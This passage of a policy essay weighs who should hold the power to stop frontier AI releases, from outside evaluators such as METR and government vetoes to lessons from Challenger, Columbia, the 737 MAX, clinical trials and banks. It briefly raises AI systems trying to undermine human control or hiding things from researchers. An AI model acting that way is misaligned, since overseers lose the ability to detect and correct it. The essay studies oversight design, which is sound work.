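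None of this is close to becoming law. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, Stanton reports. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation Democrats pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

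### Capture and lack of expertise

An outsider is useful only if they are more independent than the people they replace. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not more independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had shared a home or had a relationship with someone at a client could not normally audit that client. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

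Money is probably a smaller problem for METR than friendship or access. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on any one lab if its main donors don't have large stakes in the labs. But an evaluator still has reason to avoid a serious quarrel with a lab that can end its access. A law guaranteeing access, or a supervisory contract that the lab could not quickly leave, would remove that reason.

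Government officials can become too close to an industry as well. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked at a lab or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms for supervisors and a waiting period before they can join a lab. This would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but also put off some of the best candidates, who could earn far more by going straight to a lab.

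Besides the shortage of experts, some of the necessary science doesn't exist yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and labs don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute.

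This uncertainty affects what power an outsider can use well, but it is not a reason to trust the lab's leaders more, since they face it too. In hacking, evaluators can check whether a model turns a real flaw into a working attack, as OpenAI did with Astra, so a regulator could set a fairly clear standard. For loss of control, a regulator would have to guess, and might approve nearly everything or nearly nothing. A reasonable law could give the government a full veto over models with dangerous hacking abilities now, and begin with mandatory access and disclosure for risks that nobody can yet measure.

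### Leaks and delay

Every outsider with access gives thieves another way to steal a lab's secrets. Suppose a lab has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, and each of three outside evaluators adds an independent 1 per cent chance. The yearly chance of at least one serious leak rises to about 4.9 per cent. If the stolen material helped a careless lab catch up, the evaluators might have added more risk than they removed.

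Hackers have already tried to get into METR. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at its expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was accessed in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

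Evaluators can do their work without taking secrets out of the lab. METR's team uses Anthropic-issued laptops and the company's own tools, which should keep most of the sensitive material on systems that Anthropic protects. The evaluators can then publish their conclusions without the technical details. But a lab can also cite security to hide embarrassing evidence, so someone other than the lab should be able to judge whether a redaction is necessary.

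Delay is a bigger problem for government approval than for the other arrangements. A three-month review could take up most of the time before a model's successor is ready, and people who want to use the model to find software flaws would have to wait. But reviewers can do much of their work while the lab is still training the model. An embedded evaluator who has followed the work for months needs less time at the end than an agency that receives a file on the final day. A regulator could also let hospitals or security teams use a model before its public release.

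### Political misuse

The American government has already influenced a release without any law requiring its approval. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, which suggests the concern was hacking. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

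A staggered release was a sensible way to limit the danger while defenders began to use the model, and OpenAI later did something similar with Astra. The worry is that the government exercised its power through an informal request, which comes without a published standard, a deadline or a right of appeal. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but a company that needs the government's goodwill in other matters would hesitate. An official who decides which customers get a powerful model early could also favour a political ally or make a critical newspaper wait, though nothing in Stan's account suggests that the administration did so.

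In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

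The Pentagon's argument deserves some weight, because an army that relies on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change how it behaves. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The ruling against the company still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

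The dispute concerned how a customer could use a model, not whether Anthropic could release it. Even so, it suggests that a government will not always be more cautious than a company. A government with a veto could not directly force a lab to release anything, but it could hint that it would approve the lab's next model sooner if the lab dropped its limits on military use. The lab should therefore keep its own right to refuse, so that a dangerous release needs the consent of both.

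Courts can correct an abuse, but they may be too slow to help. OpenAI went from preparing GPT-5.6 to selling GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months. If a lab's appeal took that long, its model would be outdated by the time it won permission to release it. Amodei's defined process would help if it included written reasons and a deadline of a few weeks for appeals. It would also help if the agency that judged models bought none of them and the president could not dismiss its leaders over a single decision. The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so this last safeguard might not survive a challenge.

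## What stop powers have done in other industries

Hardly anyone has yet stopped a frontier model against a lab's wishes, so most evidence about how stop powers work comes from older industries. Much of it is in official inquiries into disasters.

### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal in time. They didn't want to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier shuttle flight.

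Their advice was nearly a veto. George Hardy, a senior official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the other engineers, and Thiokol faxed NASA a recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

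Thiokol withdrew its refusal to endorse the launch, so NASA never had to override it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "at the urging of Marshall" and to please a major customer. A formal rule requiring Thiokol's consent would probably have changed nothing, since its managers could overrule their engineers and depended on NASA for business.

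The burden of proof had also shifted. Contractors normally had to show they were ready to fly, but that night Lund's team tried to show that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified.

In July 1985, after an earlier flight damaged a seal, NASA placed a constraint on further shuttle launches, but Marshall's booster manager waived it six times in a row. The launch director, the shuttle programme manager and the associate administrator above him had the final say on launching Challenger, but they didn't know about the constraint, the waivers or the engineers' objections. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference about those objections. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known. People may overestimate their own caution after a disaster, but he had no chance to stop the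 launch over these problems because he didn't know about them.

The engineers had two advantages that AI researchers lack. They could ask NASA to launch only at temperatures it had already flown in, whereas every new frontier model goes beyond earlier ones in some way. They could also name the part that might fail and explain how, while a lab's safety staff may have only a worrying test score.

### Columbia

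NASA responded to the Challenger disaster by creating a safety office at its headquarters. But the office's head had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency. Those staff still got most of their funding from the programmes they were checking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the shuttle programme was in effect buying as much safety oversight as it wanted. The programme listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

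In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and its seven crew members died.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's report for Flight International, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Shuttle managers could not have overruled the authority's refusals on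 their own.

NASA set up an authority of this kind in its chief engineer's office, and a task group that reviewed the changes was satisfied, according to SpaceRef. The shuttle then flew 22 more times without a fatal accident before it retired in 2011, but that is weak evidence that the reform worked. At the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

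An AI lab could copy the independence of NASA's technical authority more easily than it could copy the authority's job. The authority had thousands of written requirements to enforce, whereas a lab has few that are precise enough to enforce. NASA also had no rival about to launch a similar shuttle, so its managers couldn't argue that a refusal would be pointless.

### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. Good Morning America reported that the FAA delegates part of this work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required. Some Boeing employees therefore acted for the FAA and could withhold its approval, although Boeing paid them. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of these employees said they felt "undue pressure" from Boeing's managers, according to the House Committee on Transportation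 and Infrastructure (2020).

The 737 MAX went into service with software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The first of two crashes came in October 2018. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed in March 2019. The FAA grounded the plane only after many other countries had done so.

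The power to stop the Boeing 737 MAX failed for different reasons before and after the first crash. During certification, some of the people who held that power answered to Boeing, and the FAA officials above them may not have understood enough to step in. One Boeing employee wrote in 2015 that FAA officials at a presentation on the plane were "like dogs watching TV". After the crash, the FAA had a warning and the authority to act on it, but waited to ground the plane. Foreign regulators acted first, and they didn't need the FAA's permission to close their own airspace. Similarly, the European Commission could restrict an AI model in Europe even if American authorities had not.

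The committee's majority staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" along with Boeing's mistakes and secrecy. But an expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation. It warned that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's remarkable safety record, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The panel had a point. A regulator would understand an aircraft less well without the manufacturer's engineers, and an AI model less well without the lab's staff. That is a reason to let the lab's staff run the tests, but it doesn't require letting the lab's managers control the careers of the people who approve the results.

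The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, complained that the plane was "compliant and not safe". AI regulators are in a worse position because they have no comparably detailed standards for a model to comply with. More would therefore depend on the judgment and independence of whoever approved the model.

### Clinical trials

Drug development is one of the few industries in which people routinely consider whether to stop. In many large trials, an independent monitoring committee examines the results while the trial is still running. The company paying for the trial usually doesn't see the comparison between the treatment groups until the end, so the committee can find out that a drug is killing people before the company does. The committee can normally only advise the company, which decides whether to stop the trial.

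Many committees use a stopping boundary set before the trial begins. Under the well-known Haybittle–Peto boundary, the committee recommends stopping early for benefit only if chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. The usual standard for a single analysis is one in 20. The boundary is stricter because each extra look at the data increases the risk of a false positive. A committee that looked five times and used the usual standard each time would wrongly find a difference in about 14 per cent of trials of a drug with no effect.

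Suppose a trial has 500 patients on a new drug and 500 on a placebo when the committee meets. If 60 patients on the drug and 90 on the placebo have died, chance would produce a gap that large about 8 times in 1,000, so the trial continues. If 100 patients on the placebo have died instead of 90, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000, and the committee recommends stopping.

Committees often need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In December 2006, Pfizer announced that the committee monitoring its trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, had counted 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 among the others. With about 7,500 patients in each group, chance would produce such a gap about 7 times in 1,000. This evidence would not have been enough to stop the trial for benefit under the Haybittle–Peto boundary, but the committee recommended stopping. Pfizer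 ended the trial and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

Pfizer's decision is good evidence that a refusal can work without being binding. But a drug company that ignored advice to stop would still need a regulator to approve the drug, and hospital ethics boards could halt enrollment in the meantime. Advice carries more weight when people with binding powers are likely to hear about it. An AI lab that ignores its safety advisers faces much less of this pressure.

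A clinical trial's stopping boundary would work poorly for AI. It depends on counting deaths in two comparable groups, so some patients have to die before the trial can cross it. It would therefore be no use against a danger that might kill thousands of people the first time it appears. A lab could still copy the trial's procedure by setting the standard before anyone sees the results and showing the results to an independent committee before its executives.

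### Risk managers at American banks

The banking industry offers something the inquiries don't, a comparison of many companies over many years. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which own banks and together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the strength of a company's risk management using six measures:

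- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They compared these scores with tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares on its worst 5 per cent of trading days each year. When a company scored one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4 per cent lower, which means a loss of about 4.4 per cent instead of the typical 4.7 per cent. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was 13.2 per cent, or a loss of about 4.1 per cent. Companies that had scored well before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

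This doesn't prove that powerful risk officers made banks safer. Cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and take fewer risks. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any lasting difference in caution, but a recent scare could still lead a bank to cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's score from how much other similar-sized banks had strengthened their controls after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The link remained, though they still consider the two explanations very difficult to separate.

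The study also measured the risk officer's status, but none of the six measures shows whether the officer could block a trade. It therefore supports giving a lab's safety chief senior rank and an attentive board committee, but it can't show whether a veto would add anything. Banks also have share prices that reflect their risks every day, but labs have no similar measure of how close they are to a catastrophe.

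In the same study, the banks that did worst in the 1998 crisis did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards. If AI labs behave the same way, a near miss won't reliably lead to better safeguards unless someone outside the lab insists on them.

### Credit Suisse

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had far more formal authority over Credit Suisse than anyone has over an AI lab. It carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and made 382 recommendations, 113 of which it rated high-risk or critical, according to Investment Executive's *A series of unfortunate events doomed Credit Suisse*. It had completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Customers still lost confidence and withdrew so much money that the bank came close to insolvency in March 2023, and its rival UBS took it over.

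FINMA maintained that it had "exhausted its options and legal powers". FINMA (2023) asked for new powers, including a regime to hold senior managers personally responsible, and FINMA (2024) said it also could not impose fines or intervene earlier. It never used its strongest power, which was to withdraw the bank's licence. Closing such a large bank could have set off the financial crisis FINMA was trying to prevent. A regulator that can choose only between mild measures and closing a company will usually choose the mild measures.

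From 2017 FINMA had also eased Credit Suisse's capital requirements, which might otherwise have forced the regulator to act. Without the easing, the bank would have fallen below the legal minimum in 2022, as *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* explains. An inquiry by the Swiss Parliament (2024) criticised the easing and called FINMA's supervision ineffective. But it blamed the crisis on years of mismanagement at the bank, did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused it, and credited them with preventing a global crisis. It is hard to know whether tougher action in 2022 would have saved the bank or brought the run on it forward.

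An AI regulator could avoid part of this dilemma. A bank can collapse because its supervisor has lost confidence in it, but a lab that can't release one model can keep selling its others. Some proposals would give an outside supervisor the power to block a single release or training run, which would be much easier to use than the power to shut down the company.

### The assembly line

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord that can stop the whole line. Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise that nobody may punish a worker for pulling it. The cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't solve the problem before the car leaves that workstation, so a false alarm causes very little disruption. Workers pull the cord often, which makes it an ordinary request for help rather than an accusation.

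A company can grant this power on paper without making it safe to use. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could halt an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". But the board found that people sometimes disregarded the safety "time-outs" staff called, and that engineers had shared their fears about the foam in emails that never reached the mission's managers.

OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work unless they can quickly show that an alarm is false resembles the assembly-line cord, because a short pause in one experiment costs little. Stopping a release, however, may cost a lab hundreds of millions of dollars, and the occasion arises only a few times a year, so nobody gets used to it. An assembly worker can also usually see that a door doesn't fit, while a researcher may not be able to see that a model is hiding something.

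Rehearsals could make up for some of this lack of practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and want independent observers to watch the test. They also warn against judging people by how often they stop something, and suggest that the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them is a better sign. To protect junior staff, they would tell an outside supervisor who raised an objection but keep the name out of the public record.

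### What the cases have in common

Warnings have to reach someone who can act on them while there is still time to stop. NASA's senior officials didn't hear the warnings about Challenger. In a clinical trial, by contrast, the monitoring committee is the first to see evidence of harm. But having the information isn't enough, as the FAA showed when it delayed grounding the 737 MAX after the first crash.

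The person with the power to refuse also has to be hard to remove or pressure. Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and the employees who acted for the FAA depended on Boeing. The Columbia board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose director serves for at least eight years. That programme keeps technical decisions separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and encourages staff to bring bad news and minority opinions to its leaders.

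Finally, people need to be accustomed to stopping. Trial committees and Toyota's workers treat it as part of the job, but FINMA's power to withdraw a licence was so drastic that using it would itself have been an emergency.

These lessons come from a biased selection of cases, since governments investigate disasters much more thoroughly than refusals. The six shuttle flights that went ahead under waivers before the Challenger disaster all landed safely. A strict rule against waivers would have delayed those six flights as well as Challenger's last. The delays would have been easy to see, but no inquiry would have credited the rule with saving a crew.

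The Columbia board looked at organisations with good records. The Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force launches verified by the Aerospace Corporation, an independent body, failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. But the board chose these organisations because they had done well, and didn't look for others with equally independent safety staff and poor records. The Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

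Mistaken refusals are even harder to identify. If a regulator turns down a good drug, the patients it would have saved don't know who they are. People can sometimes recognise a good refusal, but usually because someone else went ahead. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration repeatedly declined to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Her decision became famous because the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it. If no other lab releases a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, there may never be similar evidence of whether OpenAI was right to withhold it.
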